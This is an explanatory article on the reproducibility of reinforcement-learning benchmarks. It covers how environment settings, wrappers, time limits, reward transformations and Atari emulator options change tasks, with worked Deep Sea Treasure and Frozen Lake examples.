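# Reproducibility of reinforcement-learning benchmarks: environment settings, defaults and fair comparison

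## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark consists of

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The learning program is the *agent*, and the program it acts in is the *environment*. A benchmark is one or more environments that many research groups use to compare their learning algorithms. Each group trains an agent on the benchmark and publishes the score. Atari games, simulated robots and puzzles on a small grid have all served as benchmarks. The scores are comparable only if every group ran the same task, but an environment is software with settings, so groups that name the same benchmark may have run different tasks.

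### A small example

Frozen Lake is a grid of four rows and four columns. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used environment library Gymnasium, documents the rules on its page *Frozen Lake*. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom right. Four of the sixteen tiles are holes. At each step the agent receives the number of the tile it stands on, from 0 to 15, and chooses to move left, down, right or up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The ice is slippery by default, so the agent moves in the intended direction with probability one third and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability one third. The run ends when the agent falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps.

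One such run is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, which here is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions ("on tile 0 go down, on tile 4 go down, on tile 8 go right", and so on). A learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high average return.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

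- a set of states $S$ (in Frozen Lake, the sixteen tiles);
- a set of actions $A$ (the four moves);
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (the slipperiness of the ice);
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, also lists five parts, but he includes a probability distribution over starting states and leaves out the discount, though he notes that many authors include it. A benchmark should specify all six parts, because somebody has to choose each of them.

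With a discount, the return of an episode with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the *value* of a state under a policy is the average return an agent collects from that state onwards. The discount can change which policy is best. If the ice is not slippery, the shortest safe route across Frozen Lake takes six moves. Without a discount, that route and one that wanders for 90 moves both return 1, and the agent has no reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the short route returns about 0.95 and the long one about 0.41. Castro points out that two agents with different discounts are therefore pursuing different optimal policies. On Atari games, researchers normally report the undiscounted sum, whatever discount the agent trained with.

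In Frozen Lake the agent observes the full state. In many other environments it observes only part of the state. For example, a single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving. The formal model for these environments is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and a rule for which observation the agent receives in each state.

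Researchers usually define their algorithms in this mathematical language and then test them on environments written in code. Castro argues that they should state explicitly in their papers how the mathematics maps onto the code. This mapping is easy to see for Frozen Lake, but the code for larger environments contains many choices that alter the states, actions, transitions or rewards. Readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name alone which choices the researchers made.

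### The interface, and where settings enter

Most of the environments in question share one programming interface. It goes back to Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, who standardised the environment and deliberately left the agent to the researcher. Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe its design. Two functions do nearly all the work. `reset` draws a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action, draws the next state from the transition function, and returns the new observation, the reward and two flags for whether the episode has ended. An episode of Frozen Lake looks like this:

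```
env = gymnasium.make("FrozenLake-v1")
observation, info = env.reset(seed=42)
over = False
while not over:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    over = terminated or truncated
```

Settings enter this short program in at least five places.

Users pass *constructor arguments* in the `make` call. Frozen Lake has five, which set the map, whether the ice is slippery, how slippery it is, and the rewards for the goal, a hole and plain ice. They can change the task a good deal. Suppose a user turns slipperiness off and sets the reward for each step onto plain ice to −0.3, leaving the goal at 1 and the holes at 0. The six-move route to the goal then has an undiscounted return of 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5, while stepping right and then down, into the nearest hole, returns −0.3. The best policy is therefore to enter a hole as quickly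 as possible, although the environment is still named FrozenLake-v1.

A *wrapper* is code placed around an environment to change its observations, actions, rewards or episode length. For example, it might convert a game's screen to a small greyscale image or limit all rewards to between −1 and 1.

The *time limit* is a wrapper that `make` adds by default. It caps Frozen Lake episodes at 100 steps. According to the Farama Foundation's source code for `make`, the user can override the limit with one argument or remove it by setting that argument to −1.

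The *simulator version* matters wherever a separate program computes the physics. Gymnasium's walking and crawling robots run on the MuJoCo simulator. According to a compatibility table from the Farama Foundation, version 5 of these environments needs MuJoCo 2.3.3 or later, version 4 needs 2.1.3 or later, and versions 2 and 3 need an older package, mujoco-py. Two researchers who both use version 5 may therefore be running different releases of MuJoCo.

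The *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator and determines its sequence of draws. The Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation advises passing a seed to the first `reset` and never again. Later resets then continue the same random sequence, whereas passing the same seed every time would start every episode with the same draws. The generator that samples random actions is separate and needs its own seed, so the "seed 42" reported in a paper may have fixed the slips on the ice but not the agent's exploratory moves.

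An environment's *configuration* is the full set of these values, including software versions. The *default configuration* is the one a user gets without changing anything, and a configuration with even one default changed is a *custom configuration*.

### Why the order of wrappers matters

Wrappers are nested. `make` builds the bare environment, puts two wrappers around it that check for programming errors, and then adds the time limit. Any wrappers the user adds go outside these. An action passes inwards through the layers and the result passes back out, so each wrapper works on the output of the layers inside it.

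Two researchers could both truthfully report "action repeat 4, time limit 100" but give their agents different numbers of decisions, because they applied the two wrappers in a different order. The action-repeat wrapper, a type common in video games, repeats each action four times. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list one called RepeatAction, new in April 2026. The time-limit wrapper adds one to a counter whenever something calls its own `step` function, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common* shows. If the time limit sits inside the repeater, each decision by the agent uses four counts, so a limit of 100 allows 25 decisions. If it sits outside, the agent gets 100 decisions and the environment runs for up to 400 steps.

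The order in which wrappers are applied can change the task or only the measurement. For example, Gymnasium's wrapper for logging scores adds up the rewards that reach it. If Frozen Lake's goal reward is set to 10 and another wrapper clips rewards to at most 1, the logger records a successful episode as 10 when it sits inside the clipping wrapper and as 1 when it sits outside. The agent receives the same rewards either way.

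### Termination and truncation

An episode can end through *termination* or *truncation*. Termination occurs when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, such as a hole, a goal or a fall. Truncation occurs when something outside the task, usually a time limit, ends the episode even though the agent could have continued.

The distinction between termination and truncation matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping. They estimate the value of a state from the reward just received, $r$, plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, $\gamma V(s')$, instead of waiting for the whole return. No rewards follow a termination, so the learning target is just $r$. After a truncation the future value is not zero, so the target should be $r + \gamma V(s')$, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

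Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, the discount factor is 0.99 and the time limit is 1,000 steps. If the robot never falls, every state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct target at step 1,000 is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a learner that treats the time limit as a termination uses a target of 1. Because the robot's observations do not include the time step, the same upright posture has a target of 100 at step 500 and 1 at step 1,000, and the learner settles on a value between the two.

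The mistake was easy to make in the original Gym, where `step` returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending and put the reason in a side field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations ignored the side field. Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with the two flags in the program above. The developers rejected designs that would have kept old code running, because that code would have gone on making the error without anyone noticing.

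The best behaviour can also depend on whether an environment signals an ending as a termination or a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly those laps, even if the car is on course to crash just past the line, because nothing after the finish counts. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it takes the last stretch more safely and collects less reward within the race.

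*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that only help with training. If the limit is part of the task, running out of time is a true termination, and the agent's observation should include the time remaining, since otherwise two situations with very different prospects look identical. If the limit only helps with training, running out of time is a truncation, and the learner should bootstrap from the last state. Experimenters need to know which kind of limit applies, and they cannot tell from the number of steps alone.

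### Rewards with several parts

Some environments return several rewards at once, one for each objective. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) models such tasks as Markov decision processes with vector rewards, so a policy's value is also a vector. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. *Linear scalarisation* reduces the vector to a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1, which any ordinary algorithm can then maximise. This can miss policies on the Pareto front. If three policies are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), all three are on the front, but no weights make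 the middle one best, because it always scores 4 while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. *MOMAland* (2024), a library of multi-objective environments with several agents, includes a wrapper that applies the weighted sum. The weights are then part of the configuration, like any other setting.

### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

*Reproducing* a result means obtaining it again from the original code and configuration. *Replicating* it means reaching the same conclusion with independently written code or new runs. A result can be reproducible but not replicable, for instance if it depends on a lucky seed or on a quirk in one implementation of the algorithm.

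A fair comparison of two algorithms requires the same task and the same code for everything except the algorithms themselves. Reproducible scores don't guarantee this. Suppose one group trains on Frozen Lake with slippery ice and another with the slipperiness turned off. Both publish everything, and anyone can reproduce both scores exactly. If the second group scores higher, that is no reason to prefer its algorithm, because its task was easier. Brockman and colleagues recognised this problem at the outset and promised a new version label whenever an environment changed.

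Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of how much all this matters in practice. Mathematical proofs establish how a change of settings affects the best policy, whatever the learning algorithm, as long as their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments, which change either the environment or the algorithm's code and keep the other fixed, can trace a difference in scores to its cause, but only for the environments and algorithms tested. Case reports of benchmarks that changed while keeping the same name show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Statistical studies repeat the same training with different seeds to measure how large a gap between two scores can arise by chance. Surveys of published papers measure how often researchers report their settings, but cannot by themselves determine whether an unreported setting changed a result.

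## What can be proved about settings and best solutions

Deep Sea Treasure is simple enough that readers can check on paper how a setting affects its best solutions. The agent controls a submarine on a grid ten columns wide and eleven rows deep. It starts in the top left corner and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. The seabed gets deeper to the right, and one treasure lies at the bottom of each column. Each step gives two rewards: −1 for time, and the value of the treasure if the submarine reaches one (otherwise 0). Reaching a treasure ends the episode, and more distant treasures are worth more.

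Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed the Deep Sea Treasure task in 2011. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021), Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues analysed it mathematically, added a harder variant in which the submarine burns fuel, and published code for both. Eight of the fourteen papers tabulated in *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2022) tested algorithms on Deep Sea Treasure, and *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) still uses it.

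### Three classes of setting

*Display settings* change only what is drawn on the screen. In the Cassimon code, `render_grid` draws the grid lines and `render_treasure_values` prints each treasure's value on it. Neither affects an agent that receives its position as numbers, but both could affect one that learns from the picture.

*Difficulty settings* change how easily an agent finds the best solutions but not which solutions are best. One example is the choice of observation. The original task gives the agent its own coordinates, so it has to discover and memorise where the treasures are, while the newer variant gives the agent its position relative to every treasure. The time limit is also a difficulty setting as long as it is at least 19 steps, the distance to the farthest treasure. The original limit of 1,000 steps, the 200 used in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*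 (2020) and the 50 used in *gTLO* (2022) therefore all allow the same best solutions, but an agent that explores at random has less time to find the farthest treasure in 50 steps than in 1,000. A limit of 18 would put that treasure out of reach and so change the task.

*Task settings* change which solutions are best. Treasure values are the obvious case.

Cassimon and colleagues separate the display options from the other settings, which they warn can change both which solutions an agent finds and how quickly it finds them. These two effects are worth separating because the speed of learning also depends on the algorithm.

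### Treasure values

Two tables of treasure values are in common use. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list both and call them the original and the convex version. The last two columns below show each treasure's value after subtracting 0.9 for every step.

| Moves right | Moves down | Steps | Original value | Convex value | Original, net | Convex, net |
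|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8.2 | −0.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11.5 | −1.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 14.0 | −1.3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 16.1 | 7.9 | **8.0** |
| 6 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 50 | 20.3 | 37.4 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 | 74 | 22.4 | 58.7 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 124 | 23.7 | **106.9** | 6.6 |

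The step counts are the shortest possible. Each move changes one coordinate by one, so reaching a treasure takes at least as many steps as its distance right plus its distance down, and a submarine that travels along the surface and then straight down takes exactly that many. In both tables, a treasure that takes longer to reach is worth more, so no route in the table dominates another, and all ten are on the Pareto front.

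Published scores give an independent check on these lengths. Researchers often grade a set of solutions by its *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area containing every outcome that is better than a chosen reference point on both objectives and dominated by some solution in the set. With the original values and a reference point of 0 treasure and −200 time, the ten routes have a hypervolume of 22,855. Kanazawa and Gupta report the same number for their algorithm, which found the whole front. With the convex values, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reference time of −19, the hypervolume is 241.73, which also matches their figure.

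The price of 0.9 per step is a linear scalarisation in another form. If treasure has weight $w$ and time has weight $1-w$, a route of $n$ steps to a treasure of value $V$ scores $wV - (1-w)n$. Dividing by $w$ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

$$V - cn, \qquad c = \frac{1-w}{w},$$

so choosing weights amounts to choosing a price $c$ for each step. At a price of 0.9, the best treasure in the original table is the farthest one, worth 124. In the convex table it is the one worth 16.1, nine steps away. An agent that learned to fetch the sixth treasure would be optimal in one version and very poor in the other, though the map, the moves and the weights are identical.

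In the original table, no treasure worth between 1 and 124 is ever the best choice, whatever the penalty per step. To see why, plot value against steps and draw a straight line from the nearest treasure (1 step, value 1) to the farthest (19 steps, value 124). The line rises by 123/18, or about 6.83, per step. At 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 17 steps its height is about 14.7, 28.3, 42, 48.8, 55.7, 83, 89.8 and 110.3. The treasures at those distances are worth only 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50 and 74, so all eight lie below the line. For any penalty, a point on the line scores a weighted average of what the two end treasures score, so it cannot beat the better of them, and a point below the line scores less than the point directly above it on the line. The agent should therefore take 124 if the penalty per step is less than about 6.83 and 1 if it is more.

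*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also counts two policies for the original task, which is why its authors built a new map. In the experiments in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the radial algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each fixed set of weights, found only the two ends of the front. A weighted sum misses eight of the ten original treasures, although the three "local concavities" that Cassimon and colleagues mention could suggest that it misses only three. The treasures worth 16 and 50 are among the eight because they stand out above their immediate neighbours but are still below the straight line between the two ends of the front.

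The usual score barely drops when an algorithm misses those eight treasures, because the reference point is so distant that the treasure worth 124 accounts for nearly all of the area. The two end treasures alone have a hypervolume of 22,462, or 98% of the maximum, and the radial algorithm's published average is about 22,437. With a reference time of −20 instead of −200, the two end treasures would score 142 out of a possible 535, or 27%. Readers need to know the reference point to interpret the score, even though it is not part of the environment.

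In the convex table, every treasure is a best solution for some weighted sum. Without a discount, the treasure worth 20.3 lies exactly on the line between its two neighbours, so it is never the only best solution, but it ties with them at a step penalty of exactly 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is the only best solution for step penalties from about 0.49 to 0.50.

A stronger discount can remove points from the front. With a discount factor of 0.95, the treasure worth 16.1 has a discounted value of 10.68. The four treasures beyond it take longer to reach and have lower discounted values (10.59, 10.42, 9.86 and 9.41), so the nearer treasure dominates all four and the front shrinks from ten points to six. The map in *Dynamic Weights* was designed for a discount factor of 0.95, with values chosen so that each treasure is best for roughly a tenth of the possible weights.

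The default table depends on the software. The Cassimon code uses the original values unless the user changes them. In MO-Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of multi-objective environments, `deep-sea-treasure-v0` uses the convex map instead, according to the library's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page. MO-Gymnasium's *Release Notes* (2024) list a separate concave version added in March 2023 and a mirrored one added in March 2024. Two researchers who both report "Deep Sea Treasure, default settings" may therefore have run tasks with different best solutions.

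### Collisions when only treasure and time count

In the original task, a submarine that tries to move into rock stays where it is and loses a step. Cassimon and colleagues state that a run containing such a collision is never on the Pareto front, and the proof is short.

If a run reaches a treasure of value $V$ in $n$ steps and one of its actions is a collision, the submarine is in the same cell before and after that action. Without the collision, the remaining $n-1$ actions take the submarine through the same cells to the same treasure. The outcome improves from $(V, -n)$ to $(V, -(n-1))$, so the shorter run dominates the longer one. The same deletion works for every other collision in the run.

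The remaining runs, which never reach a treasure, are not on the front either. With the original limit, they score 0 for treasure and −1,000 for time. Moving down once from the start scores 1 and −1 with the original values, which is better on both objectives.

The proof relies on the submarine's cell being its entire state, so that deleting the action does not affect what follows. It also requires deterministic movement. If a current sometimes pushed the submarine sideways, the same list of actions would not always visit the same cells.

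In some versions, including the one that Kanazawa and Gupta used, moving into the cliff ends the episode. A run that crashes at step $k$ then scores $(0, -k)$, which the nearest treasure dominates, so the ten best solutions are unchanged. But the rule makes the task harder to learn, because an untrained agent that moves at random will end many of its episodes by hitting the cliff before it has seen a distant treasure.

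### Adding fuel

The variant by Cassimon and colleagues has a third objective, and the collision proof no longer works there. The submarine no longer moves one cell at a time. It has a velocity, and at each step the agent chooses an acceleration from −3 to 3 in each direction, which makes 49 possible actions. For the horizontal direction,

$$v'_x = v_x + a_x, \qquad x' = x + v'_x,$$

and the vertical direction works the same way. A submarine that does not accelerate coasts at its present speed, up to a default maximum of 5 in any direction. If the move would cause a collision, the submarine stays where it is and its velocity drops to zero. The fuel reward is

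$$r_{\text{fuel}} = \begin{cases} -(a_x^2 + a_y^2) & \text{if the move causes no collision,} \\ 0 & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

Because fuel use is squared, accelerating gradually uses less fuel. Reaching a speed of 3 in one step uses 9 units, while reaching it in three steps uses 3. The package documentation, PyPI's *DeepSeaTreasure Environment*, describes a different rule, under which an acceleration of 3 usually uses 3 units. Under that rule, both approaches use the same amount of fuel, so the trade-off between time and fuel is different. Users can set the fuel used at each acceleration level with the `fuel_cost` option, so anyone rebuilding the task needs the actual values.

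Cassimon and colleagues point out a loophole in the formulas, which let the submarine stop without using fuel by hitting a wall. Suppose the submarine is moving right at speed 3 with a wall just ahead. Braking with an acceleration of −3 uses 9 units of fuel and coasting into the wall uses none, but either way the submarine finishes the step in the same cell at speed 0. At speed 5 the advantage of coasting is larger, because braking takes two steps and at least 13 units of fuel.

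The earlier proof fails here because the submarine's state now includes its velocity, which a collision changes. If we delete the collision from a run, the submarine arrives at the next action still moving, and the remaining actions take it somewhere else. Repairing the run would require braking, which uses fuel, so the repaired run may be worse on one objective and better on another. Cassimon and colleagues tried to extend their proof to this case but could not, and they left open whether a collision can be part of a best solution.

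One run worked out from their formulas suggests that the submarine can reach the treasure worth 124 in 20 steps with 2 units of fuel, provided that the edge of the grid counts as an obstacle. The submarine accelerates right by 1 and coasts along the surface, reaching the last column in nine steps. On the tenth step it hits the edge and stops. It then accelerates down by 1 and reaches the treasure ten steps later.

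The submarine cannot reach that treasure on 2 units without a collision. Two units are just enough to start it moving right and start it moving down, with none left for braking. The treasure is nine columns across and ten rows down, so the submarine would have to start moving down one step before it started moving right. That first step down would land on the nearest treasure and end the episode.

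Running out of time can also be a best solution in this variant. A submarine that sits still for all 1,000 steps scores 0 for treasure, −1,000 for time and 0 for fuel. Reaching any treasure requires at least one acceleration, which uses at least one unit of fuel. No other run can match the idle submarine on fuel while beating it on treasure or time, so idling is on the Pareto front. Cassimon and colleagues say in their 2022 survey that this solution is theoretically optimal but not useful, and leave it out of their analysis.

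To rule out the collision loophole, researchers can switch on `implicit_collision_constraint`, which makes a collision return lower rewards than any normal action can produce. According to PyPI, the gap is 1, so for treasure and time, whose normal minimums are 0 and −1, a collision returns −1 and −2. Cassimon and colleagues say the option guarantees that collisions are sub-optimal. In the original task, collisions are already sub-optimal, so the option can only affect learning, which makes it a difficulty setting. With fuel as an objective, it may remove solutions from the front, which would make it a task setting.

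Cassimon and colleagues could not prove everything they wanted to about the new front, so they computed it. An exhaustive search took 33.22 hours on 28 processors and found 25 solutions, plus the idle one. Several of the ten treasures appear in more than one solution, with different trade-offs between time and fuel, while the treasures worth 5 and 24 do not appear at all.

The treasure worth 5 is missing from the front partly because a single diagonal push, which uses 2 units of fuel, carries the submarine to the treasure worth 8 in four steps. Any run to the treasure worth 5 also uses at least 2 units, so it could be on the front only if it took fewer than four steps, and the search found no such run on the front.

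Nine of the 25 solutions lie inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, so no weighted sum of the three objectives can select them. Cassimon and colleagues compare this with the three local concavities of the original task, but the equivalent figure for that task is eight of ten solutions. By this measure, the newer task is easier for algorithms that use weighted sums.

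For a finite, deterministic task, an exhaustive search is as conclusive as a proof if the code is correct. But it covers only the configuration that was searched, and the authors say their written proofs are likewise limited to the default options. A user who changes the treasure values, acceleration levels or fuel costs would have to run the search again.

### Reward wrappers

Many wrappers change the reward rather than the map or the moves, and some of these changes provably preserve the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the standard result, identifying two such changes for tasks with a single reward.

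Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's return by that constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the agent maximises a weighted sum of several objectives, the constant has to be the same for all of them. For example, if a wrapper divides only the treasure values of the original table by 10 and the penalty is 0.9 per step, the farthest treasure is now worth 12.4 − 17.1 = −4.7 and the nearest 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The best choice changes from the farthest treasure to the nearest, although the Pareto front still consists of the same ten routes. MO-Gymnasium includes a wrapper that normalises a single element of the reward vector, and using it with fixed weights changes the effective penalty per step.

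The other safe change is *potential-based shaping*. Designers often add a bonus for progress to guide an agent that would otherwise rarely find a reward, but a careless bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, moving forward earns 2 and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, for ever. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

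The remedy is to charge for lost progress exactly what the agent earned for gaining it. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $n$ steps nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

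If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) proves that, with several objectives, potential-based shaping likewise does not alter the true Pareto front.

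The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Suppose a wrapper on the convex table adds 1 to the reward for each column the submarine moves right and subtracts 1 for each column it moves left. This is potential-based shaping without a discount, with the column number as the potential, but the potential of the treasures is not set to zero. With a penalty of 0.9 per step, the treasure worth 16.1 now yields 8.0 + 5 = 13.0 and the one worth 23.7 yields 6.6 + 9 = 15.6, so the farthest treasure has become the best. If the potential of every treasure were set to zero, the submarine would lose its accumulated bonus on arrival, and the treasure worth 16.1 would be best again.

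Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also applies when a time limit cuts off the episode. The formula must also use the same discount factor as the agent's objective, so a shaping wrapper can be safe for one agent but not for another.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which solution is best, as Müller and Kudenko also point out, because longer episodes collect the constant more often. If a wrapper adds 0.3 per step to the convex task, the penalty per step falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the best treasure changes from 16.1 to 23.7. If it adds 1, each step earns 0.1, and the submarine does best to stay at sea until just before the time limit.

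A wrapper that clips rewards to between −1 and 1 carries no such guarantee. Two paths are enough to show the problem:

- Path A gives a single reward of 10 and ends.
- Path B gives a reward of 1 on each of three steps and ends.

Clipping lowers A's return from 10 to 1 and leaves B's at 3, so A is better without clipping and B is better with it. A discount factor of 0.99 lowers B's return only to about 2.97, which does not change either ranking.

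If a wrapper clips each reward in Deep Sea Treasure separately, every treasure in the original table is worth 1. The nearest treasure then dominates all the others, and the Pareto front shrinks from ten points to one. In the convex table, the nearest treasure keeps its value of 0.7 and the other nine become 1, which leaves two points on the front. Clipping does no harm in a task such as Frozen Lake, whose default rewards are all 0 or 1.

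Ng and colleagues proved that any transformation other than these safe changes may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. A designer who knows how a particular environment behaves has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. Developers of a general-purpose wrapper cannot rely on such knowledge, because they don't know which environments people will use it with.

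### From best solutions to trained agents

All of these results concern the best solutions, not whether an agent finds them. A wrapper that provably preserves the best solutions can still greatly affect whether an agent finds them. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the most helpful guidance available. The best policy was the same whether the initial value estimates were 0, −1 or 1, but the agent learned quickly only with estimates of 0 and had not converged after 100,000 training steps with the other two.

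Kanazawa and Gupta saw such a gap in Deep Sea Treasure. Their algorithm found all ten convex solutions in each of five runs. When they removed a bonus that encourages varied behaviour, it settled on the two treasures nearest the start and never found the rest.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to larger benchmarks. The original task has 61 positions and four actions, so an ordinary table can hold the values of all 244 combinations. The default version with fuel has about 362,000 combinations. In their 2022 survey, Cassimon and colleagues describe a custom configuration of the same environment with 58 treasures and faster acceleration, which has about 339 million. The general theorems about scaling and shaping and the clipping counterexample apply at any size. The complete lists of best solutions do not, and nobody has such a list for most environments.

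Cassimon and colleagues call even their enlarged version a toy problem. They provided a `config()` method that outputs every setting, and advised researchers to always report results on the default configurations. Their analysis shows that some options change the best solutions, but they trained no agents in the 2021 paper, so the analysis does not measure how much any option changes a learning algorithm's score.

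## Experiments that change the environment and keep the algorithm

Researchers measure how much an environment setting affects the score of an agent that is still learning by keeping the algorithm's code fixed, changing the environment, training again with several seeds and comparing the scores. Much of this work uses Atari games, and one of the clearest cases outside Atari uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Some experiments change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a difference in scores.

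### The layers of an Atari game

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games in Stella, an emulator of the console. In Castro's description, the agent picks one of up to 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button), the ALE passes it to Stella, and Stella updates the game. The ALE then reads the new screen, the points scored and any lost life, and returns them to the agent. Most researchers use the ALE through a library such as Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL or Dopamine, each of which adds its own wrappers.

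The settings in the ALE and the wrappers help define the state, the action and the transition function, so these are not simply the screen, the joystick and Stella.

*Frame skip* is the usual name for action repeat in Atari games. The standard value is 4, though the ALE's creators used 5. The games run at 60 frames a second, so an agent with a frame skip of 4 makes 15 decisions a second. Atari games often draw an object only on every other frame, so the wrapper also merges the last two of the four frames, keeping the larger value of each pixel. Frame skip changes the transition function, because each step covers four frames of play, and the merging changes the observation.

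Frame skipping also makes the units of training length ambiguous. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) complain in *Beyond The Rainbow* that researchers sometimes use "frames" and "steps" interchangeably. The standard Atari training run of 200 million frames is 50 million steps, so a reader who confuses the two misjudges its length by a factor of four.

*Frame stacking* gives the agent its last four observations together so that it can detect motion. It changes only the observation. When frame skipping and frame stacking are both set to 4, the agent's input spans 16 frames of the game.

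A *minimal action set* removes joystick positions that do nothing new in a particular game. In Phoenix, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect, and the ALE cuts the 18 actions to 8. The player can still make all the same things happen on the screen, so this should be only a difficulty setting. According to the older Gym documentation, the reduced set can also depend on the game's mode and difficulty settings.

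*Random no-op starts* change the distribution of starting states. The wrapper sends the no-op action for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the agent takes over. The range differs slightly between implementations. The DQN researchers drew a number from 0 to 30, while Gymnasium's Atari wrapper draws from 1 to 30.

Castro tested several of these settings on DQN, the 2015 algorithm that first learned to play many Atari games at a human level. He used the Dopamine implementation with five seeds per configuration. He tested frame skip and frame stacking on Atari-5, five games that other researchers had chosen because scores on them predict scores on the full suite. He reports learning curves rather than summary numbers, and describes the effects of frame skip, frame stacking, the action set and ending episodes when a life is lost as potentially large.

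The frame-skip result is harder to interpret than the others because changing the frame skip also changes how far ahead in game time the agent looks, unless the experimenter adjusts the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away is weighted at 37% of its value. Those 100 decisions take 6.7 seconds of play at a frame skip of 4, but only 1.7 seconds at a frame skip of 1. Changing the frame skip also changes the number of decisions in a fixed budget of frames. Castro takes the effects of skipping and stacking together as a sign that the agent observes only part of the game's state. The effect of stacking supports this, but the shorter horizon alone could have caused the effect of skipping.

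Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow, a successor that combines six improvements, on different subsets of the games, again with five seeds each. The ranking of the two could change with the subset. A comparison therefore has to fix the list of games as well as the settings of each one.

### Sticky actions

The original ALE was deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without looking at the screen.

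*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the rewards that followed. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. In earlier work under a different protocol, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

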